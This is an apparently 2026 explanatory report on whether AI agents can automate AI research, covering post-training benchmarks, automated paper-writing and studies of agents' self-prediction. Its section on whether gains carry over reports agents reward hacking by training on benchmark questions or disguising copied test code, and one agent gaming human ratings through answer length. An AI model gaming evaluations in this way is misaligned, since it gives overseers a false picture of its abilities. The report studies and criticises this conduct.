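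In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its researchers' job, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that software cannot check. Since the evaluation-design task has produced no useful results so far, there is no trend from which to predict when models will first succeed at it.

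## Research tasks with an automatic score

People had to judge the results of METR's evaluation-design task, but a program grades most tests of AI research. The builders of these tests set the question and the measure of success, so the agent does only the middle of the research loop, from designing experiments to deciding what to try next.

Three tests from 2024 and 2025 became models for later ones. MLE-bench consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, which human experts also attempted under time limits. In PaperBench, agents replicate published papers. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *PostTrainBench* (2026) that agents with elaborate scaffolds have reached medal-level results in up to 47% of the MLE-bench contests.

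Four tests from 2026 come closer to the work of an AI company. In *PostTrainBench*, agents fine-tune small language models for a named benchmark. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they start from a much larger base model, fresh from pretraining, and try to turn it into a good assistant. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents get the code from five papers that earned distinctions at 2025 conferences, with each paper's new method removed, and look for a method of their own. In *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrite the training algorithms in ten research projects.

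The budgets differ widely. Most of them count time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training.

| Test | Budget for each run | What the agent's result is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 10 hours on one GPU | The developers' own assistant versions of the same models |
| RSI Arena, first stage | 6 days, 1,000 GPU-hours, $300 of model calls | NVIDIA's own assistant version |
| ResearchGym | 12 hours on one GPU, $10 of model calls | Older methods left in the code, and the paper's own method |
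| AI4AI-Bench | 4 hours on one GPU, then up to 12 hours to train with the new code | The project's original algorithm |

People did not attempt the same task on the same budget in any of the four. The agents are compared with finished products and published methods, so getting 76% of the way to one of them does not make an agent 76% as good as a researcher.

### What "76% of the gap" means

Benchmarks use different scales and start from different levels. Huang and colleagues therefore convert each score into the share of a gap that the agent has closed:

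share of gap closed = (agent − base) / (reference − base)

Here *base* is the model's score before the agent trains it, and *reference* is the score of the version that the developer trained for users. If the base model scores 20, the reference 70 and the agent's model 58, the agent has gained 38 of the 50 points between base and reference, or 76%. A model that scores above the reference gets more than 100%, and one that scores below the base gets a negative percentage.

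The result depends heavily on how testers measure the base models. In PostTrainBench's March 2026 results, the base models averaged 7.5%, the best agent's models 23.2% and the developers' own versions 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap. But base models often fail only because they give their answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they scored 18.1% without any further training. Measured from that score, the same agent closed about 15% of the gap.

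The 36% also depends on the method of averaging. PostTrainBench weights each of its seven benchmarks by the inverse of its gap, so the 36% is the plain mean of the seven separate shares. The shares include 89% on function calling, which requires a model to write correct commands for other software, and 9% on creative writing. Their median is about 28%.

Huang and colleagues use the median, and only over the 12 benchmarks where the reference beats the base by more than ten points. When the gap is small, noise can produce huge percentages. For example, if the base scores 50 and the reference scores 52, a model that scores 56 has closed 300% of the gap.

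### Turning a base model into an assistant

Average scores on PostTrainBench more than doubled in about six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%. Opus 4.5 followed in November with 17.1%, and Opus 4.6 then reached 23.2%. In a few narrow cases, agents trained a model to a higher score than its developer had. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%.

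Google was building a general-purpose model, though, while the agent had only one skill to improve. On its *PostTrainBench* page, Epoch AI says the overall score reflects broad post-training competence. That is true in the sense that an agent has to handle 28 pairings of model and benchmark, but each model it trains only has to do well on one benchmark.

RSI Arena, which ran in September and October 2026, is a better test of general skill because the agents did not know which benchmarks Huang and colleagues would use. They started from a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that had not learned to end its answers. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and picked the final version themselves, and all ten produced a working assistant. The best assistant, built by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to NVIDIA's assistant. The other nine closed between 32% and 57%.

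People also voted on pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. NVIDIA's assistant came first with a rating of 1,182, and Astra's came second with 1,161. Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more lists and bold text. After Huang and colleagues adjusted for this, the two were level. However, NVIDIA's assistant ran with its reasoning mode off, which may have made it easier to match.

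In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Astra's share of the gap rose to 87%, mainly because its model improved on one instruction-following test. The median change across all ten agents was two points, but eight of them narrowed the distance to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted human ratings. Still, in a final round of 65 direct comparisons, people preferred NVIDIA's answer 39 times and Astra's 18 times.

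Computing time explains little of the difference between agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours and closed 41% of the gap, while Muse Spark 1.3 used its full 1,000 GPU-hours and closed 45%. The agents spent much of their time dealing with memory errors and full storage, and waiting for GPUs. Some handled these problems well. GLM-5.3, for example, gave up on a standard training program after seven hours and 39 test jobs and wrote its own, which ran about seven times as fast.

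People still ran the cluster and stepped in once, when the agents' jobs reserved so much memory that GPUs sat idle. But people did not choose any data or write any training code. For the task people had set, this is strong evidence that agents can run a training project for several days.

### Beating an existing method

Agents have had much less success when they have to find a better method. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each of ResearchGym's five problems. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods supplied with the code.

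That run was on a problem about explaining the predictions of time-series models. On one measure, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the best older method and 0.463 for the method the researchers had removed, which came from a Spotlight paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent did worse than the best older method on the problem's other measure, so the win was only partial.

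To find out why most runs failed, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea behind each missing method. The results still fell short of the older methods on the problems where the agent produced a score that could be compared. In one case, the agent described the idea correctly but never got its code for generating training data to work. Giving the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10 did not help either. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that the agent had more trouble carrying out ideas than coming up with them.

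Kirgis and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Claude Opus 4.8, which completed all the engineering but showed poor judgement. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and agents have become much better at engineering since then. ResearchGym's results therefore probably understate what agents could do on the same problems in late 2026.

Chi and colleagues tested newer models in August, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. After an agent changed the code, they used it to train a model from scratch and scored that model on a measure the agent could not check. On their scale, 0.1 is the result of the original algorithm and 1.0 is a perfect result. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166. Opus 5 had the best average of any model, at 0.250, which is about 17% of the way from the original result to a perfect one. In 124 of the attempts, the agent's version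 did worse than the original algorithm.

These low averages are weak evidence of how far agents are from human researchers, because nobody could reach 1.0 on some of the tasks. On one task, a score of 1.0 would require a language model to predict every next piece of text with complete certainty.

One task also has a large effect on the best results. Agents must train a model to solve puzzles over several moves. The original code uses reinforcement learning, but some agents got a perfect score by having the model imitate the moves of a program that solves the puzzles. The best configuration, Opus 5 at medium reasoning effort, averaged 0.288 over all ten tasks but 0.209 without this one.

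### Large automated searches

In other experiments, agents have beaten people by trying many options. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model, roughly as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, to a fixed quality as fast as possible. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents in a 2025 benchmark based on the speedrun recovered only 46% of the speed-up that people had achieved, even with hints. Kirgis and colleagues write that in 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had agents search widely over training configurations and reported that they beat its human baseline. The speedrun suits this kind of search unusually well because each trial produces a clear number.

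The April 2026 Anthropic project by Wen and colleagues is closer to ordinary research. Several agents worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A program scored each method the agents tried by how well the resulting strong model performed.

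Researchers usually report results on this problem as the share of the gap closed between a base score and a reference score, much as in RSI Arena. The base is the weak model's accuracy, and the reference is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers.

Kirgis and colleagues describe the outcome as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison", meaning that the agents beat what some people achieved with limited effort. That may be well short of what a larger team could do. A fair budget is also hard to set, since parallel agents can test far more methods than a few researchers can in the same number of days. Testing more methods against one score also makes it more likely that the winner's lead is partly luck.

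### Known methods and new ideas

Most of the gains in these tests come from methods that researchers already knew. In PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on fine-tuning with worked examples. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and always as a second step. Agents wrote up to ten versions of the same training script, changing the data and settings, but seldom switched to a different method. In RSI Arena, all ten agents began with public collections of instructions and answers, and six then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, another standard technique.

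ResearchGym gave the agents more freedom, but they made little use of it. One of its research problems is how to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 attempts at this problem and found that all of them combined the same two known techniques under different names. The agents usually settled on an approach early, often one close to the code they had received, and then varied the details.

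Chi and colleagues used a language model to classify what agents changed in AI4AI-Bench. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only how the training run went, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 also changed how the model learns, for example by altering the error that training tries to reduce. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%. Stronger models also made such changes more often, so the changes may explain only part of the difference in scores.

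Even the deeper changes mostly use known techniques in new ways. One task is to shrink a language model by deleting some of its parameters in a single pass. An agent added a stage that trains the smaller model to copy the original model's outputs, which cut the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53.4 to about 13. Training on a larger model's outputs is common, but the original code did no training, so the agent had to notice that training was allowed and would help.

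Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* is the best-known attempt to let an agent change anything in a training program. The agent edits the code for a small language model and tests each version in a five-minute run. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over settings and did worse than classical optimisation programs, which don't use a language model.

Some of the progress also comes from people. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents written procedures for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records, based on the experience of human engineers. The procedures raised GPT-5.4's PostTrainBench score from 23.2% to 26.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other systems that improved scores by adding structure to the agent's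 work.

Reliance on known methods barely weakens Clark's argument, since he expects methodical refinement to bring most progress. The important question for him is how far known methods can go. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach about 30% on PostTrainBench fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, which would close roughly half the gap to the developers' results. They thought that closing the rest would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from more capable models or entirely new approaches. In RSI Arena, Astra closed three-quarters of a similar gap using only standard fine-tuning and training on pairs of answers. The two tests use different models, budgets and benchmarks, but the result suggests that known methods can take agents further than Rank and colleagues expected.

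### Whether the gains carry over

An agent that knows how it will be graded can raise its score without improving the model. Researchers call this reward hacking. When Rank and colleagues extended PostTrainBench to more agents, they used a language model to look for cheating and found 23 cases across five agents. Some agents trained their models on the benchmark's questions. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. In one case, it changed only the names of functions copied from test problems.

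A run caught cheating gets only the base model's score. Detected violations therefore pull an agent's average down, while undetected ones push it up.

Huang and colleagues found no training on test sets in RSI Arena. They had kept the choice of benchmarks secret and warned that cheating would score zero. Astra twice found questions from public benchmarks in its own training data, removed them and started again from the base model. These precautions make Astra's 76% better evidence of a general improvement than a high PostTrainBench score on a single benchmark.

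Improving a model's benchmark results didn't always make it better for users. In the first stage of RSI Arena, models with better benchmark results also tended to get better human ratings, with a correlation of 0.72. In the second stage, the correlation fell to 0.30, which could easily be chance with only ten models. After studying the votes, one agent concluded that answer length was "the only lever" and trained its model to write longer answers.

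The measures can diverge widely. In the second stage, the model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash produced gained 68 points in human ratings relative to NVIDIA's assistant but lost 18 points of the benchmark gap. It also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, which the agents' instructions had not mentioned. Much of the benchmark loss came from answers without the final line that the scoring program checks for, so the model's scores may understate its knowledge.

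Skill at one kind of scored task may not transfer to another. ML-Master, which had the best results on MLE-bench at the time, did so poorly on ResearchGym that Garikaparthi and colleagues moved its results to an appendix. MLE-bench uses Kaggle contests, which come with a fixed dataset and a clear target, while ResearchGym requires agents to propose a method and get it working across several datasets.

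None of the four tests shows whether the agents' methods would work on the largest models. Even in RSI Arena, the agents trained a model much smaller than the best models that companies sell. A change that helps at that size may do nothing or do harm in a training run that costs thousands of times as much.

### How much results vary between runs

An agent can do very well on a problem in one run and fail in the next. On ResearchGym's problem about forgetting, the GPT-5 agent's accuracy averaged 31% over three runs, but its best run reached 80%. Averages over many tasks can hide such swings. Over three runs, Opus 4.6's overall PostTrainBench score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but its score on function calling alone had a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

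In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) used a much larger sample: they had GPT-5 generate 555 machine-learning tasks and then attempt each one up to 256 times. It improved on the starting code consistently in 32% of the tasks, only in some attempts in another 33%, and never in the remaining 35%. A single attempt would therefore have been misleading for many of the tasks. The proportions may be different for tasks written by people, since GPT-5 wrote both these tasks and their starting code.

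Huang and colleagues ran each agent in RSI Arena only once. Astra was 19 points ahead of the next agent, which makes its first place fairly convincing. Six of the others closed between 41% and 52% of the gap, and a second run could easily put them in a different order.

This unreliability matters much less when scoring is automatic. If each run had an independent one-in-15 chance of success, as in ResearchGym overall, 15 runs would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success. At $10 of model calls per run, they would cost $150 plus the computing time, and a program could find any success among them. Repetition might not help on every problem, since ResearchGym's only success came on one of its five problems. On an open-ended question, a person or the agent would also have to recognise which of the 15 results was good.

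## Open-ended research, from question to paper

When no program can score a result, a person has to judge it. Developers of AI systems that write whole papers have relied on conference reviewers, who already judge human research.

### A paper that passed workshop review

The best-known of these systems is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with academic partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The more open-ended one needs only a broad topic to start. A language model drafts proposals, each with a problem, a method and an expected result, and searches academic databases to avoid repeating existing work.

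The system then searches through a tree of experiments. Each node is a program and its results, and each program can run for up to an hour. Sometimes the system picks a program that crashed and tries to fix it. Otherwise it takes the most promising working program and writes a variation. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning the settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. A language model chooses the best program from each stage as the starting point for the next. The model also chooses the measures of success, according to a longer version of the same paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). Finally, the system fills in a conference template from its notes and looks for papers to cite.

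Lu and colleagues submitted three of the resulting papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which. They scored one of the three papers 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) gives its title as "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization".

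The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If three papers each had a 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, and on average about two would. One acceptance is therefore slightly fewer than expected, though the accepted paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

People also filtered the output at every stage. They chose the three papers by checking that the idea fitted the workshop, the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and the formatting was right. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But an autonomous system would then have had to pick out the good ones itself. The code check is especially important because one of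 the system's common failures is implementing the main idea incorrectly.

Intology's system Zochi reportedly met a higher standard in 2025, when the language-processing conference ACL accepted its paper for the main proceedings. But according to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and respond to the conference's reviewers. It is hard to tell how much this help contributed to the acceptance.

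Peer review is also under more strain. Submissions to NeurIPS's main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026).

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their design a shadow evaluation. The original papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The authors who graded the results also knew each question better than an anonymous reviewer would.

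The first question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The agent had to find a way to change individual traits, test whether the traits could be combined, and check whether they affected some behaviour it had not trained for.

The second question, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. These models read some labelled rows and predict the labels of new ones without further training. If the new rows differ from the old ones, accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The agent had to design a detector that, without seeing the correct labels for the new rows, raises an alarm when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes. The detector also had to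 use a property specific to this type of model.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. The agent had $3,000 for model calls, further credit for GPUs, its own virtual machine and full web access. It could hand work to other agents and get reviews of its drafts from several AI tools.

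People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were unreadable. None of this help was specific to either research question.

### What the authors wrote in their reviews

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the paper on personality traits, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the one on detecting falls in accuracy. Both were confident in their verdicts.

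| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Africa called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". The agent had studied five traits, such as cheerfulness and formality, with no clear reason for choosing them. It measured each trait mainly by counting how often the model used words from a list associated with that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the count could rise even if the model had only picked up vocabulary. Even according to the paper, changing the parameters worked no better than an existing technique that adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. Africa couldn't see what practical problem the new approach solved.

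Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and claimed that no such signal could. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The paper also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions, but he considered it essentially the same as published methods. The detector beat two other methods on artificial data, scoring 0.76 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but scored only 0.60 on real data.

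The reviews also had positive comments. Nguyen praised the paper's honesty about its limitations. Africa was interested in the unexpected result that a model could learn the style of a badly behaved AI without learning to behave badly. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and kept GPUs running for hundreds of hours. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. When a new result later seemed to overturn that agent's main finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Of the eleven who answered the question about failures, nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve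 and seven expected it to cherry-pick results, but neither happened.

### How the projects went wrong

Both agents gave up on good ideas too early. The agent studying personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using small or artificial datasets. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper about why the problem couldn't be solved.

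A small test that fails to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. In the fine-tuning example, suppose the true gain from putting the examples in order is three percentage points and the standard error is also three points. The experiment would then miss the effect most of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one such test will usually drop good ideas as well as bad ones. These agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they kept ending up with weaker ones.

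The agents also left money unspent. The agent on the first question used just over a third of its $3,000, and the other used about 40%. Both could check their budgets at any time and had instructions to use what remained. One finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents learn from human text how much a person gets done in an hour and underestimate how much more they can do.

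The agents also gradually lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Each agent had credit for one review from the best AI reviewing tool available, but only one used it.

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause of these failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents failed to abandon an early conclusion. If the second explanation is right, an agent might only need to start again with an empty context. The scaffold already let the agents hand a problem to a new agent with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely used this to start over.

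### How much two rejections show

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The scores and reviews are stronger evidence than the count, since both papers fell well below an acceptable standard and the agents failed in similar ways. Two earlier practice runs, with the model's reasoning turned off, had the same problems and even worse writing.

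The reviewers helped write the study, knew that the papers came from AI, and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged the papers too harshly. A comment by Africa suggests that this objection has some force. He complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's own, though he said he would leave this out of a real review. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were clearly poor, and they have published the reviews so that others can judge them. Several of the main criticisms also don't depend on preferring a particular solution. For example, one can see that a few failed signals don't rule out all others without knowing Nguyen's answer, and the agents' own AI reviewer made a very similar criticism.

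The scaffold might also have held the agents back. Its bug made one agent restart its session 14 times and the other five, and each restart erased some of what the agent was tracking. Kirgis and colleagues note that the two papers were similarly poor even so. They also repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Sol spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a real dataset, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but its experiments were still too small and produced no original contribution. The author reviews that Kirgis and colleagues published cover only the two Opus papers, so their conclusion about Sol rests on their own assessment.

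More time might have helped the agents, since the original authors spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues respond that they gave the agents only one question from each paper, and that both Opus agents left much of their budgets unused. They had also based the computing budgets on the original authors' estimates of what each question required.

The study is good evidence mainly about mid-2026 agents in general-purpose scaffolds, and weaker evidence about newer models. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so the researchers could not test Anthropic's best model, and stronger models have come out since. The improvement from turning on reasoning suggests that a better model could write a better paper.

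The team discloses that some of its main members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is not imminent, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The team also acknowledges that AI companies may not need this kind of open-ended research to automate much of their work.

### An industrial problem with many possible solutions

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, September 2026), a study at Nokia Bell Labs, gave agents a partly open-ended problem. The agents had to build a system that finds the right document for resolving a fault in a telecommunications network. They could change how the system represented documents, generated training examples and learned, but they had a clear score to improve, which was the share of fault reports for which the system ranked a correct document first.

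| System | Correct document ranked first | Correct document in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| One fine-tuned model, designed by people | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Several models combined, designed by people | 25.1% | 46.1% |
| Best system built by an agent | 34.3% | 63.0% |
| Nokia's best internal system | 38.0% | 78.3% |

The best agent reached 90% of the internal system's result on the measure it was trying to improve, but only 80% on the top ten. Its 17 experiments cost $150 to $200 in model calls. The study took ten weeks, while people had needed about ten months to build the internal system. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the agents started from data, code and tests that the earlier work had produced.

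Nokia's system combines several models, generates extra training data and reorders the results in a second step. Min and colleagues told some of the agents about these techniques, but no agent tried them. Instead, the agents adjusted a single model, often without looking at evidence that could have guided them. For example, one agent raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) without checking how long the documents were.

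Min and colleagues recommend that people "direct" such projects by defining the options the agent should explore. Without this guidance, the agents mostly tuned standard settings such as the learning rate. Min and colleagues also report that agents needed "babysitting" because they stopped early despite instructions never to stop, repeated old experiments or left GPU memory unused. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to repair the setup scripts instead of running experiments. The team eventually wrote a short program that kept restarting the agent until a person stopped it.

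They conclude that it made little difference which model they used or whether agents worked alone or in teams, but their results don't really support the claim about teams. The five agents working alone scored between 27% and 34%, while the three teams scored between 20% and 27%, and every team did worse than every lone agent. One team ran 132 experiments and still did worse than a lone agent that ran nine. The campaigns also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that teamwork caused the lower scores.

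### Measuring the choice of experiments

In both studies, agents carried out experiments better than they chose them. TasteVal tests the choice of experiments separately by having the same coding agent, based on Opus 4.8, run the experiments for every participant. Other tests have models choose between written options without running any experiments. Many models change their answers when the order of the options is switched, so *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders.

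Sherburn and his co-author Oliver Jaffe wrote eight new tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts. Each participant had up to 120 hours in total and could use one GPU for 40 of them. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Sherburn and Jaffe ran 20 models released from 2023 to 2026, usually six times per task.

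They report two measures, and it helps to see how each works:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) / (expert's final score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. For the compute multiplier, Sherburn and Jaffe compare how many hours the expert's and the model's runs took to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

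Until December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months, much like the performance multiplier. The recent doubling times of 3.0 and 14.6 months can both be right, because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert gets a quarter of the way to their final score in one hour, half of the way in two hours and 90% in 20 hours. Three models that finish at those levels after using all 40 hours would get these results:

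| Model's performance multiplier | Expert's time to reach the same score | Model's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 hour | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.5 |

Both multipliers double between the first model and the second. Between the second and the third, the performance multiplier rises by 80%, but the compute multiplier rises tenfold. So steady growth in final scores can look like a sudden acceleration in compute efficiency as models approach the expert's level. This could explain some of the break in December 2025, although the actual calculation is more complicated because it compares the oldest models with GPT-4 instead of the expert.

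Newer models also make better use of long runs. GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 GPU-hours in only 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. The faster trend matters to a company short of computing time for experiments.

Both trend estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the faster trend and 8.4 to 29.8 months for the slower one. The models have a much clearer advantage in cost. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the GPU, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in wages. Spending more on the models might improve their results further.

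TasteVal still gives participants a score to aim for, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues didn't have. To find out how much this helps, Sherburn and Jaffe hid the scoring method on four tasks. The compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Both multipliers fell by a little more than half, so there is no sign here that newer models are improving more slowly when the score is hidden. The experts never attempted these versions of the tasks, and they might have done worse on them too.

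Sherburn and Jaffe also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final solutions and found no structural component that was new to the literature. Most of the successful solutions combined known techniques. The experts' solutions had no new structural components either, so this result doesn't show that the models are less creative than people. Forty hours of experiments may be too little time to produce a new component.

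The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. In the best human runs, they first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the fine-tuning example, it might have accepted the three-point gain and built its next experiment on it.

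Models also have room to improve at predicting experimental results. Sherburn and Jaffe gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same runs, and asked them to predict each score. A simple method is to guess that the score will be the same as last time. The models closed about half the gap between that method's error and the minimum error that random variation allows.

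## Whether models can predict their own success

An agent working alone has to predict its own performance as well as the results of its experiments. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied how well models estimate the chance that an answer they have already written is true, and the chance that they know an answer they have not yet written. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with showing that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. But most models have been far too optimistic about agent tasks, which can go wrong at any of dozens of steps.

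### Three measures of self-prediction

Most of the studies use some of these measures:

overconfidence = average predicted chance of success − actual success rate

Brier score = average of (predicted chance − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure

AUROC = chance that a random success had a higher estimate than a random failure, with ties counting as half

Overconfidence is a calibration error. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination, so lower is better.

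Suppose three agents each complete five out of ten tasks:

| Agent | Estimates | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for the five tasks it completes, 85% for the five it fails | 40 points | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| B | 50% for every task | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 80% for five tasks, of which it completes four, and 20% for five, of which it completes one | 0 points | 0.80 | 0.16 |

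Agent A ranks the tasks perfectly but has the worst Brier score because its estimates are much too high. Anyone with a record of its past results could correct for this by treating every estimate below 90% as a predicted failure. A cutoff like this wouldn't help with agent B because it gives every task the same estimate.

Agent B is still a useful baseline. A forecaster who always states an agent's true success rate, *s*, gets a Brier score of *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 50%. If an agent's own estimates score worse than this, its users would do better to rely on its average success rate instead.

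### Estimates before starting

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in a single attempt, and separately tried to solve them. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task in hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

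Every model Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, an ability measured by AUROC. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling the tasks apart, but the researchers found no such trend for Llama or GPT. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

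In the second experiment, each model received nine coding contracts in a row, which paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told the outcome before seeing the next contract.

Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of all contracts were winnable. If a model accepts a share *a* of the winnable contracts and a share *b* of the others, then:

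average profit per contract = $0.50 × (*a* − *b*)

A model that accepts every contract or none therefore earns zero on average, while one that accepts only the winnable contracts earns an average of 50 cents per contract offered. A model that accepts 95% of the winnable contracts and 90% of the others averages 2.5 cents. If it instead accepts 70% of the winnable contracts and 30% of the others, it averages 20 cents.

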